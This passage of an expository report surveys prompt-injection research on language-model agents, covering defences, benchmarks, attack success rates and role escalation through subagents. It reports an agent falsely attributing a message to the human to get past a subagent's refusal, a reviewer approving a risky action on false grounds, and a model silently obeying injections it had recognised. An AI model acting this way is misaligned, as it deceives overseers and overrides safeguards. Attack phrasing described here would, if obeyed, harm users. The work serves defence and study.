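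The offsets also gave limited protection against an attacker who adapts. When GPT-4o kept revising the injected text, the harmless-data model resisted 57.2 per cent of attacks with offsets and 39.9 per cent without. Against the strongest jailbreaks, in which users themselves ask for something harmful, no model resisted more than 4 per cent. An offset could hardly help there, since it would correctly mark the request as the user's.

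### A quarter turn for data

ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, gives data tokens their own starting vectors by applying a fixed rotation, whereas Wu and colleagues use a learned offset. ASIDE works in four steps.

1. The software that assembles the input labels each stretch of text as instruction or data, according to where it came from. The buyer's request is instruction, and the seller's email is data.
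2. The model looks up the usual starting vector for every token.
3. For data tokens only, it takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) becomes (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …).
4. All the vectors go into the first layer, and the model continues as normal.

The rotation turns a pair such as (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Every data token turns the same way, so "clutch" stays as close to "gearbox" in the seller's email as it was before. The model can therefore reuse what it has learned about words, although it needs some fine-tuning to adapt to the rotated vectors. The rotation itself has no values to learn. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

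They fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with special markers and a written explanation of which part was data. The separation score measures how often a model ignores a stray question in its data that it would answer among its instructions. The score's increase ranged from 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B.

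The Mistral figure overstates the improvement. With the rotation, that model answered only 25.3 per cent of the questions placed among its instructions, down from 45.0 per cent, so it had become worse at following instructions in general. Qwen3-8B is a better example, because its separation score rose from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent and it also answered more of the questions placed among its instructions.

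The rotation also lowered the success rate of prompt injections, though many still succeeded. The table shows averages over the six models. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code, and StruQ is the set of print-a-word attacks that Wu and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
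| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attack at the end | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attack at the beginning and end | 45.0% | 36.0% |

The StruQ averages hide large differences between models. With the attack at the end, rotation reduced the success rate from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent on Mistral, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent on Llama 2 7B and from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 figure without rotation also varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

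To check that the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues took the trained Llama 3.1 model and 1,000 cases with a stray question in the data, and gave the words of that question their ordinary, unrotated vectors. The model then answered the question almost twice as often. This is cleaner evidence than the false-label test on offsets, because the model's training and the text stayed the same and only the vectors for the question changed.

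In the same comparison, learned offsets brought no consistent gain in separation, and on Qwen3-8B the score fell by more than ten points. This may be partly because the offset fades in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with either offsets or rotation. In later layers, the probe's accuracy on the model with offsets fell to about its level on an ordinary model, but it stayed higher with rotation.

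### Marks in every layer

If a mark of source fades as the text passes through the network, it can be added again at later layers. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) add a separate role vector at each layer, much as many models now add position information throughout the network and not only at the input. On Llama-3.1-8B this takes about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005 per cent of the total. They compared the method with special markers and with offsets added at the input, and trained every version on the same attacks.

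They then attacked the models by using gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the reply, to search for tokens that make the attacker's preferred reply as likely as possible. The attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often with a mark at every layer. The mark's strength inside the network therefore matters, even when the training is the same.

The origin label in *Origin Is All You Need* works as an extra term in the attention score, added to the usual measure of how well two tokens match in content:

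score(*i*, *j*) = match(*i*, *j*) + *B*(origin of *i*, origin of *j*)

*B* starts out strongly negative when a token from the user or the model attends to untrusted text, so that text has little effect on the token. The researchers fine-tuned models with this design, and a control without it, on the same 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contained injections. Both resisted more than 99 per cent of attacks on test cases similar to the training data. On a benchmark with different tasks and styles of attack, the control based on Mistral 7B failed 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent for the new design. As with the offsets, the mark made the most difference against unfamiliar attacks.

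It also held up better against attackers with full access to the model. On LLaMA-3-8B, one gradient attack succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time with no defence, 3.2 per cent after training alone and 1.4 per cent with the new design. For a second attack, the figures were 48.4, 19.7 and 1.6 per cent.

When the researchers switched off the attention term in the finished LLaMA model, it obeyed 72.0 per cent of injections in the test similar to its training data, compared with 32.5 per cent for the original model. The origin vectors at the input still labelled every token, so the model had apparently come to depend on the attention term to keep untrusted text out and had not learned to discount that text by its label. But removing a part that a model was trained with can also disrupt the model in other ways.

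The researchers acknowledge a drawback to the design behind these low failure rates. It suppresses everything in untrusted text, facts as well as orders. In the training examples, only the injected sentence was labelled untrusted, while the passage around it was labelled trusted. This assumes that the software can already identify the injected sentence. In the van case, it could identify only that the whole email came from the seller. If it labelled the email untrusted, the delegate would have trouble reading the mileage, and if it labelled the email trusted, the design would not suppress the counterfeit line.

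*Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests another kind of annotation, which uses neither extra tokens nor steering vectors, against attackers who can optimise against it. A gradient attack broke the defence as first trained. The researchers then trained the model on a collection of such attacks, but like the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments, it learned only as much as its examples required. It blocked those attacks but not new ones, and the attack success rate fell to 28 per cent at best before rising again. Training worked better against an attacker that could shift the vectors of the injected text directly, within set limits, instead of choosing particular tokens. The original attack then failed in most cases, and ordinary performance fell slightly.

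### Hierarchy training on an unchanged design

Developers more often leave the design unchanged and train models on conflicts between messages of different rank. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way at OpenAI. The higher-ranking message set a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a second model kept revising a lower-ranking message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program checked each reply, and the training rewarded replies that followed the rule.

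After training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its robustness on an internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44 to 100 per cent, although the training tasks were simple rules about replies. Since the model's design hadn't changed, a good part of its earlier failures must have come from what it had learned.

Guo and colleagues also found a shortcut much like the one in GPT-3.5. A model can do well on many conflicts just by refusing whenever a password appears. To prevent this, they included requests that looked forbidden but weren't, for instance because the system message marked the password as not confidential. When they left these examples out, the model learned the shortcut. Its average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, so it would have looked better to someone who measured only resistance to attacks.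 But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3.

The harmless lookalikes make the model read what the higher-ranking message allows, which is better than teaching it to refuse. But the hostile text in this training is still always in the lower-ranking message, the arrangement that Wang and colleagues criticised, so a model could do well partly by recognising hostile text. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two ordinary text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the competing replies. This training data may offer less to memorise, because neither instruction has to look like an attack.

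Persistent attackers still sometimes succeeded against the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 per cent against the trained version, even though they made about 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. When the team trained another model to attack the trained version, the attacking model's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

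### How much a mark on every token removes

ASIDE gives the best estimate of what a mark can do by itself, because its training contained no attacks. By the averages in the table, of the attacks that succeeded without the rotation, it stopped about two-thirds on BIPIA's text tasks, but only a fifth of the StruQ attacks placed at both the beginning and the end. The shared starting vectors of ordinary models are therefore one cause of the confusion, but they account for less than half of it on most of these tests.

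In the remaining failures, the model had information about the text's source but didn't make full use of it. In the Llama 3.1 model with rotation, internal states distinguished data from instructions perfectly at the first layer and better than in the other designs after that. But 15 per cent of the injected words activated a direction that normally responds to instructions, compared with 39 per cent without the rotation.

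The most likely reason is that ASIDE's training gave the model little cause to use the mark. In ordinary examples, a model can usually find the task from the wording alone, without checking which words are marked. Training on attacks gives it a reason to check, and in the experiments by Wu and colleagues this training had a larger effect than the offsets. Swapped examples give it a better reason, because the same sentence is the task in some examples and the material in others, so the wording alone can't show which it is. Training on swapped examples with a mark on every token would test this explanation. If the remaining failures came from a lack of such examples, most of them should disappear. If many persisted, the model would probably be recognising the source and obeying anyway.

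Even if a model used the mark perfectly, it wouldn't distinguish the seller's question about viewing times from his counterfeit note, because every word of his email would have the same mark.

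## Tests on agents that read tool outputs and retrieved documents

The training experiments used short inputs with a single task and some material to work on. A working agent reads inboxes and web pages, and a single sentence there may lead it to call another tool. Since 2023, researchers have planted such sentences in the material agents read and counted how often the agents acted on them. By varying the sentences, they have also learned something about why agents obey them.

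### Three early benchmarks

BIPIA (2023) is the simplest of the standard tests. It places an attacker's instruction at the beginning, middle or end of an outside text. The model has no tools, so the test measures only whether its answer follows the instruction.

InjecAgent, from 2024, tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool. In some of its 1,054 cases, the attack harms the user directly, for instance by moving money. In others, it steals data, which requires the agent to fetch the data and then send it out.

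AgentDojo, also from 2024, gives the agent working tools in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel agency. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal or both.

The wording and position of an injected instruction affected how often models obeyed it. On InjecAgent, an agent built on GPT-4 obeyed 24 per cent of the plain instructions, and the rate nearly doubled when the attack also told it to ignore earlier instructions. On both BIPIA and AgentDojo, instructions worked best at the end of the material. The strongest attack compared in AgentDojo was a message that claimed to come from the user and addressed the model by name. Naming both the user and the model correctly made the attack slightly more effective,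 but a wrong name made it much less effective. The van seller would know the buyer's name if the buyer's delegate signs its emails for her.

On both benchmarks, attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, partly because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task for the same reason that it fails at the user's. These results are dated, since they come from models of 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since found subtler effects of wording. Ye and colleagues report that a short phrase of praise before a planted command made the command seem more like a user's and raised its success rate. Swearing did the same, especially if the real user had sworn earlier in the conversation.

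### Requests that fit alongside the user's task

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, posted an informal but much broader test on LessWrong in 2026. It covered 42 models, from 1.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, in more than 4,000 trials (more than 5,000 according to a second write-up). In a typical trial, the user asks about the weather in Boston, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool returns the weather followed by a planted request for a meaningless code word.

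Fisher's first comparison suggested that calm lines worked far better than insistent ones. But the calm line asked the model only to include the code word somewhere in its reply, while the insistent one told it to reply with only the code word. Fisher therefore added a calm line that asked for the code word alone.

| What the planted line asked for | Tone | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|---|
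| The code word somewhere in the reply | Calm | 85 of 96 (88.5%) |
| Only the code word | Calm | 33 of 96 (34.4%) |
| Only the code word | Insistent | 37 of 96 (38.5%) |

When the demand stayed the same, changing the tone made a difference of only four points. Fisher concludes that models follow an instruction in a tool output when they can also do the user's task, and resist when following it would mean visibly dropping that task. This is worrying because real attacks usually ask for something extra, such as a link in a summary or a copy of a file. The van seller's note also asks for something extra, since the delegate can obey it and still buy the van.

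The 54-point gap between the two calm lines may not be entirely due to their different instructions. The line requesting an addition was presented as a system note and the other wasn't, so their claimed sources differed too. The scoring also favoured the line requesting an addition, because a trial counted as a success for the attacker if the code word appeared and the model didn't flag it, which nearly matches the instruction in that line.

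A second test suggests that the claimed source matters. Fisher gave 16 of the larger models the job of a support agent with a refund tool and a rule that refunds need a justification. A line planted in the customer's ticket always asked for a $500 refund, but its framing varied. The models issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials, and 12 of the 16 did so at least once. A polite aside worked in 1 of 48 trials, a calm system note in 24 of 48, and an insistent order to ignore the refund policy in 9 of 48.

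Fisher attributes the last figure to the order announcing that it broke the rules. That doesn't explain why the polite aside, which announced no violation, almost never worked. The claim to speak for the system is a more likely reason, though the lines also differed in other ways. So wording that indicates who is speaking may matter a great deal, even though Fisher's comparison of calm and insistent lines found that tone hardly matters.

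The IH-BENCHMARK results described earlier only partly support Fisher's account. Models gave way most often to requests for small format changes, but attacks were more successful on average when they asked the model to pause the user's task.

Fisher also found that capability no longer predicts resistance well. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90 trials, while Gemma 3, with 4 billion, resisted in all 90 and still answered the users' questions. Within Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, though, the larger models resisted better. Fisher thinks developers put more safety training into their flagship models, which is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

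A standard one-sentence warning in the system message to treat tool outputs as data didn't help the open-weight models, which complied with the planted line 97 per cent of the time without it and 99 per cent with it. A five-clause policy lowered compliance only to about half.

### Models that recognised the test

Some models wrote out their reasoning, so Fisher could check whether they had noticed the attack. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 identified the planted line as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials but never told the user. It complied in 39 of the 86, so it must have obeyed at least 15 attacks that it had identified. MiniMax-M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials, mentioned it in 32 and complied in five.

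Qwen's reasoning was mostly about what the tester wanted, although its behaviour looks like misranking. It guessed that the tester wanted compliance. When Fisher pasted the same material into a terminal by hand, the model guessed that the test called for a refusal and refused. A meaningless code word is an obvious sign of a test, so some of the trials probably measured a model's guess about what the grader wanted. A delegate with a real payment to make might behave differently.

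Each model in the study had only six trials per condition, so the pooled differences are convincing but comparisons between single models often aren't. Fisher found and fixed four errors in scoring and design. One error had counted models as the most vulnerable of all when they quoted the code word while refusing the request. Every reply had been saved, so Fisher could rescore the trials without rerunning them.

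The channel still affected whether the model complied. When a tool result contained an instruction to ignore the question and reply with the code word, Claude Opus 5 never complied in six trials, but it complied in all six when the same words arrived as a user message. Forged turn boundaries, an attack discussed earlier, raised the compliance rate for the tool result from zero to as much as 83 per cent.

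### Wrapping untrusted text in a mock tool call

If models give tool outputs less authority than users' messages, developers could use this as a defence. Instead of passing the seller's lines to the delegate as user messages, a developer could present each line as the result of an invented "read message" tool that the delegate never called.

Researchers have tested this idea on models that grade other models' answers. A grader reads text from a party that wants a good mark, so it has the same problem as the delegate. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether a maths answer was correct, scored a reply from 1 to 10, and chose the better of two replies. The untrusted answer appeared either in the user's message or in a mock tool result. Some versions added a warning that the answer might try to manipulate the verdict.

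For each arrangement, the researchers ran 18 searches in which an attacking model had seven rounds to improve a single text meant to earn a favourable verdict on any question. On the maths task, putting the answer in a mock tool result usually made the attacks more successful. On the other two tasks, no model reliably benefited, and some did worse.

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. When the maths answer was in a mock tool result, about a quarter of the searches found a text that succeeded on at least 97 per cent of questions. With a warning added, that success rate was still 86 per cent. When the answer was in the user's message and the system message carried the same kind of warning, the rate was 0 per cent.

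This seems to contradict Syed and Yasaei, whose models obeyed harmful instructions less often in tool outputs than in users' messages. But Syed and Yasaei's lines were instructions to take an action, while many of the successful texts here were claims that something had already checked the answer and found it correct. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to believe tools, because a search engine or a calculator is usually more reliable than the user. A model can therefore believe a claim in a tool's output even when it would be unlikely to obey an order there. The "verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions worked in a similar way.

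The van seller could benefit if a delegate refuses orders in emails but still accepts, as a fact returned by its email tool, that the buyer has confirmed a limit of 9,800.

The result may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. When GPT-5.4-mini ran the maths task with a medium amount of reasoning, the mock tool call no longer made attacks more successful, although 27 per cent of them still succeeded. That check reused old attacks rather than searching for new ones. The searches' success also varied widely from run to run, so the averages are rough.

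### Attackers who revise their attacks

Some benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can read the agent's reply and try something else. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Skilled people did better still, and Ye and colleagues describe the human success rate as near 100 per cent on leading models of late 2025, although the same models had almost perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

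Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan that we can compare with this formula. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, at least one of ten succeeded in 33.6 per cent, and at least one of a hundred in 63 per cent. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is close, but 99 per cent for a hundred, so the attempts were not independent. The model resisted every attack in some cases and was vulnerable from the start in others, so the average success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk in a particular case.

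Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1 per cent.

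Persistence explains only part of the gap, because the attacks also get better. Ye and colleagues explain the gap using Wang and colleagues' distinction between a model that has learned to identify who is speaking and one that has learned what attacks look like. A model that recognises known attacks does well on a benchmark made of them, but a person can keep rewording an attack until the model no longer recognises it. Rewording shouldn't help if the model relies on the text's source, because the text is still in a tool output.

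Training on more injection attacks doesn't necessarily protect agents. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which it left them easier to hijack. A large collection may contain thousands of slight variations of one attack, and a model trained on it could become very good at spotting that attack but learn little about any other.

### Published rates for the current models

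Public competitions now supply many of the attacks in the main benchmarks. Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. It has worked with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers to turn the results into a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The organisers chose attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked data or an unintended payment.

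In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded against the model in 1.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. The rate for most other models was between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make its score worse.

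The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. Gray Swan then added newer material, including 670 more attacks, and the rate more than doubled. Some test settings also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

Anthropic also used attackers that improve with practice. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. A later version of the attacker trained for longer and on more varied attacks. For browser agents, professional testers wrote attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused those attacks on newer models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models ran with extended thinking.

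| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with injection detectors | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since a real attacker couldn't practise on the exact scenarios or make 200 attempts unnoticed. The detectors in the third row inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also tried a product setting that combines these detectors with a classifier that can block the model's actions, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

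The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure another model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier sends possible hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and in the stronger test it sent about 64 per cent of requests there. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But because the classifier had filtered the requests, the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have contained the less dangerous attacks, so it wouldn't necessarily have resisted every attack in the rest.

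*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, directly compares the newer Claude Fable 5.2 with Gemini 4. It adds attacks modelled on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 per cent of cases on Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3 per cent on Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 per cent on Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between two and just over four points, so the test can't rank GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The success rate was also 10.0 per cent on Opus 5, and it was highest on Grok 4.5, at 91.4 per cent. The results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

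OpenAI reports separate figures for users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and for instructions hidden in tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to resist about 0.05 per cent of the override attempts and 3.77 per cent of the hidden instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which failed to resist 0.01 per cent of the override attempts and 2.87 per cent of the hidden instructions.

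So the attacks that succeeded more often came from the source with the least authority. The two sets contain different attacks, which may explain some of the difference in success rates. But deciding how to treat a tool's text is also harder, because the agent has to act on some of it, whereas the system message overrides a user who contradicts it on a protected rule.

### Recognised attacks or recognised sources

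Single attacks succeeded against Opus 5 0.4 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark and 90.93 per cent of the time when they came from the stronger coding attacker. The settings differ, and some requests to Opus 5 also went to an older model. Sonnet 5 is a cleaner case, because none of its requests went to an older model in the earlier coding test. On the same 40 scenarios, the stronger attacker raised the success rate against Sonnet 5 from 0.3 to 19.47 per cent. Both attackers' text came from outside the user's instructions, so a model that reliably discounted such text should have resisted both about equally.

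Sonnet 5 may have recognised the earlier attacks by their wording and failed to recognise the new ones. Or it may have been trying to infer who wrote the text, and the stronger attacker learned to imitate the user better. Published success rates don't show which attacks impersonated anyone, so they can't distinguish these explanations. In gpt-oss-20b, whose internals researchers could examine, successful injections did register as more user-like than failed ones.

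Opus 5's behaviour in Fisher's trials shows that a low attack success rate need not come only from recognising attacks. The planted order was harmless and identical in both channels, yet the model followed it only when it came from the user, so it must have taken some account of the source. Six trials per channel are few, but tests of this kind are more informative than another list of hostile commands. A developer who wants to know why a model's attack success rate is low could send the same harmless requests in tool outputs and as the user, then compare how often the model follows them.

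A low injection rate also doesn't guarantee that a model is careful about who has authorised what. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. But in a separate audit, Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with different safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. The van seller's story about a telephone call is such a claim.

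While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which one agent deceived another about who was giving an instruction. Fable 5.1 was directing a subagent, a second copy that does part of the work, and asked it to post a code review. The subagent correctly recognised that an instruction from a fellow agent wasn't consent from the user, and refused. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a new subagent might treat the first message it received as the user's instruction, so it started one with a message that it falsely attributed to the human. The new subagent had no way to check this, because its user messages came from Fable 5.1. Anthropic says such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored.

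## Counterparties in conversation: simulations and field reports

In most of the agent tests described so far, the attacker's text was already written in a document when the agent read it. The van seller can also reply. If the delegate haggles with him in a live chat, he can adjust each message to the delegate's last reply, and before long he has written more of the conversation than the buyer has. The software has to put his messages somewhere in the model's input, but the usual chat formats have no place for them.

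### The missing role

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the message types the main providers accept. OpenAI's two interfaces have system, developer, user and assistant messages, and a separate format for tool results. Anthropic's has system instructions, user messages and assistant messages, and puts tool results in labelled blocks inside the user messages. Google's has system instructions, user input, model output and function results. None of these interfaces has a message type for someone the model deals with on another person's behalf.

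One option is the live chat described at the start, in which the seller's lines arrive as user messages. This is easy to build because an ordinary chat already alternates between user and assistant. But the buyer's wishes in the system message are then the only sign that the seller isn't the person the model is there to help, and each exchange puts more text between that message and the model's next reply.

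The developer can instead give the delegate a tool for sending messages and return the seller's answers as that tool's output. The delegate then speaks to the buyer in its own turns and to the seller through the tool, and the buyer can step in between offers. The tool label marks the seller's text as information without authority, though in the grading experiments the label also seemed to make some models more likely to accept false claims.

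OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a model to chat services and email. According to its documentation, it labels each group chat message with the sender's name and puts it in the prompt under a heading with an instruction to respond. The owner's messages and a stranger's therefore reach the model by the same route, and a short text label distinguishes them. OpenClaw says it also strips imitated role markers from outside text, which should stop a stranger from forging a new turn. An owner can restrict who may trigger the agent, but OpenClaw warns that these lists don't generally control which quoted or earlier messages the model sees. A barred person's text may therefore still reach the model when someone on the list quotes it.

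### Software that raises a text's authority

He and colleagues studied what happens when the software around a model gives a text a higher role than it came in with. They rank the roles in a model's input, from lowest to highest, as tool, user and system, and record the level *P*(*c*) at which a piece of content *c* first enters. The software may later copy *c* into a new input at level *P*′(*c*). If *P*′(*c*) > *P*(*c*), the content has gained authority that nobody granted.

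Ordinary software features can put a counterparty's text under a user marker. When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the software usually presents the task to the subagent as a user message, although the main agent wrote it and may have taken it from a file. A goal that the software repeats until the agent finishes, or a task that it schedules for later, also comes back as a user message. Suppose the van buyer's delegate sets itself a reminder to answer the seller in the morning and copies the seller's line about the new limit into it. The next day the line arrives under a real user marker, without the seller having forged one.

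He and colleagues first showed the effect with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A project file contained a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The server's purpose was clear from its code, and the agent declined after inspecting it. In another run, the agent passed the request to a subagent, which received it as a user message and started the server. The researchers then turned on an automatic reviewer, a model that checks each proposed action. It rated the action high-risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

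The two runs differ in more than the role. The subagent also received only a short task and began work without inspecting the code, which the main agent had done. Some of the change in behaviour may come from that lost context. The reviewer's decision is better evidence about the label, because the reviewer recognised the danger and cited the user's supposed approval as its reason for going ahead.

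The main evaluation covered 13 harmful goals on six coding agents. The researchers first made ten attempts with each of three known kinds of attack that left the text in a tool output. These achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven of the 13 on Gemini CLI. When the software had turned the text into a user message, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six agents, and did so again on the three that offer an automatic reviewer. The average success rate was 97.3 per cent, but this counts only attempts in which the text had already become a user message, so it excludes attacks that fail because the main agent never passes the text on.

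Of the three failures behind the 9,800 payment, this is closest to misattribution, but the software makes the error. The subagent reads the message's label correctly and gives it the right priority. Better training on roles would therefore not help, and might make the subagent more obedient. Instead, the software would have to record where each text came from. GitLab's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) reports that when an agent sent a message from one session to another, OpenClaw stored it under the user role without noting its source. Fable 5.1 exploited the same kind of gap when it sent a subagent a message in the human's name.

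Programs also differ in how much authority they give the same text. Many coding projects contain a file called AGENTS.md with working instructions for AI agents. He and colleagues found that Codex gives this file the same rank as a user message, while Kimi and OpenCode place it above the user's messages.

### Delegates that take the other side's part

A counterparty can also be another model, as when the seller also uses an agent. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 such conversations at Salesforce. They paired 22 set-ups of a customer's agent with three of a seller's agent, for 66 configurations, and had each pair negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and saw nothing of the other side except its messages. In the hotel task, the customer's agent had a limit of $150 a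 night, and gained a point for every dollar under it and lost a point for every dollar over.

Some of the customers' agents began to talk like sellers. In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a booking, and the customer's agent confirmed the same booking back to the hotel and said it looked forward to welcoming the guest. In another, an agent meant to buy batteries formally offered to sell the supplier 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this echoing. They had GPT-4o read the completed conversations, which were 93.2 per cent of the total, and mark every case in which an agent adopted the other side's role.

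The echoing rate ranged from 5 to 70 per cent depending on which model played the customer, and was highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o agents echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but only 17 per cent of supply negotiations. Models with reasoning switched on echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 37.7 per cent for models without it, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue did not help either.

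These figures depend on the judge. GPT-4o, which judged the conversations, agreed with human reviewers on 91.1 per cent of 150 conversations. But on a separate sample, it found echoing in 28.0 per cent, while three other models found it in between 38.3 and 46.2 per cent. Echoing is a lapse in role, which need not cost the customer money. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a camera. The customer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

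Shekkizhar and colleagues don't state which role carried the other agent's messages, but the models' reasoning suggests that it was the user role. One customer's agent, about to thank the hotel, reasoned that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". Another wrote that the user wanted it to book a room, and then planned to send the details back to the user. Its reasoning treated the customer who wanted the room and the hotel selling it as the same user. This is the study's most direct sign of a model merging its principal with a counterparty, and it is what one would expect if the counterparty's messages occupied the principal's place in the input.

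The researchers attribute the echoing to training, which nearly always casts the model as the service provider and the human as the customer. This fits their finding that customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents. The two explanations are compatible, because a chat format that puts the seller in the user role repeats the arrangement from training. Separating them would require running the same negotiations with the seller's replies arriving as tool outputs.

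Echoing began on average at about the customer's eighth turn, well after the opening instructions. The researchers tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to its own earlier messages every few turns. One customer's agent had already started speaking as the hotel, and it continued to do so even as it copied the reminder into its message to the hotel.

A two-part reply format worked better. Each reply contained a short statement of the agent's role and the message itself, and only the message went to the other side. Echoing fell from 32.8 to 9 per cent of conversations, but this drop overstates the format's effect. The 9 per cent figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the model that echoed most often, couldn't combine the format with tools.

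Echoing doesn't quite fit any of the three failures, since nobody gives the delegate an order or a false account of who wrote what. It is closest to misattribution, but the delegate is wrong about its own identity. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that CAMEL's developers had already described "role flipping" as a serious problem in their 2023 system, in which two models cooperate on a task. Both models in CAMEL were working toward the same result, whereas a delegate that flips roles in a negotiation may start arguing for the other side's price.

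### Agents on a shared chat server

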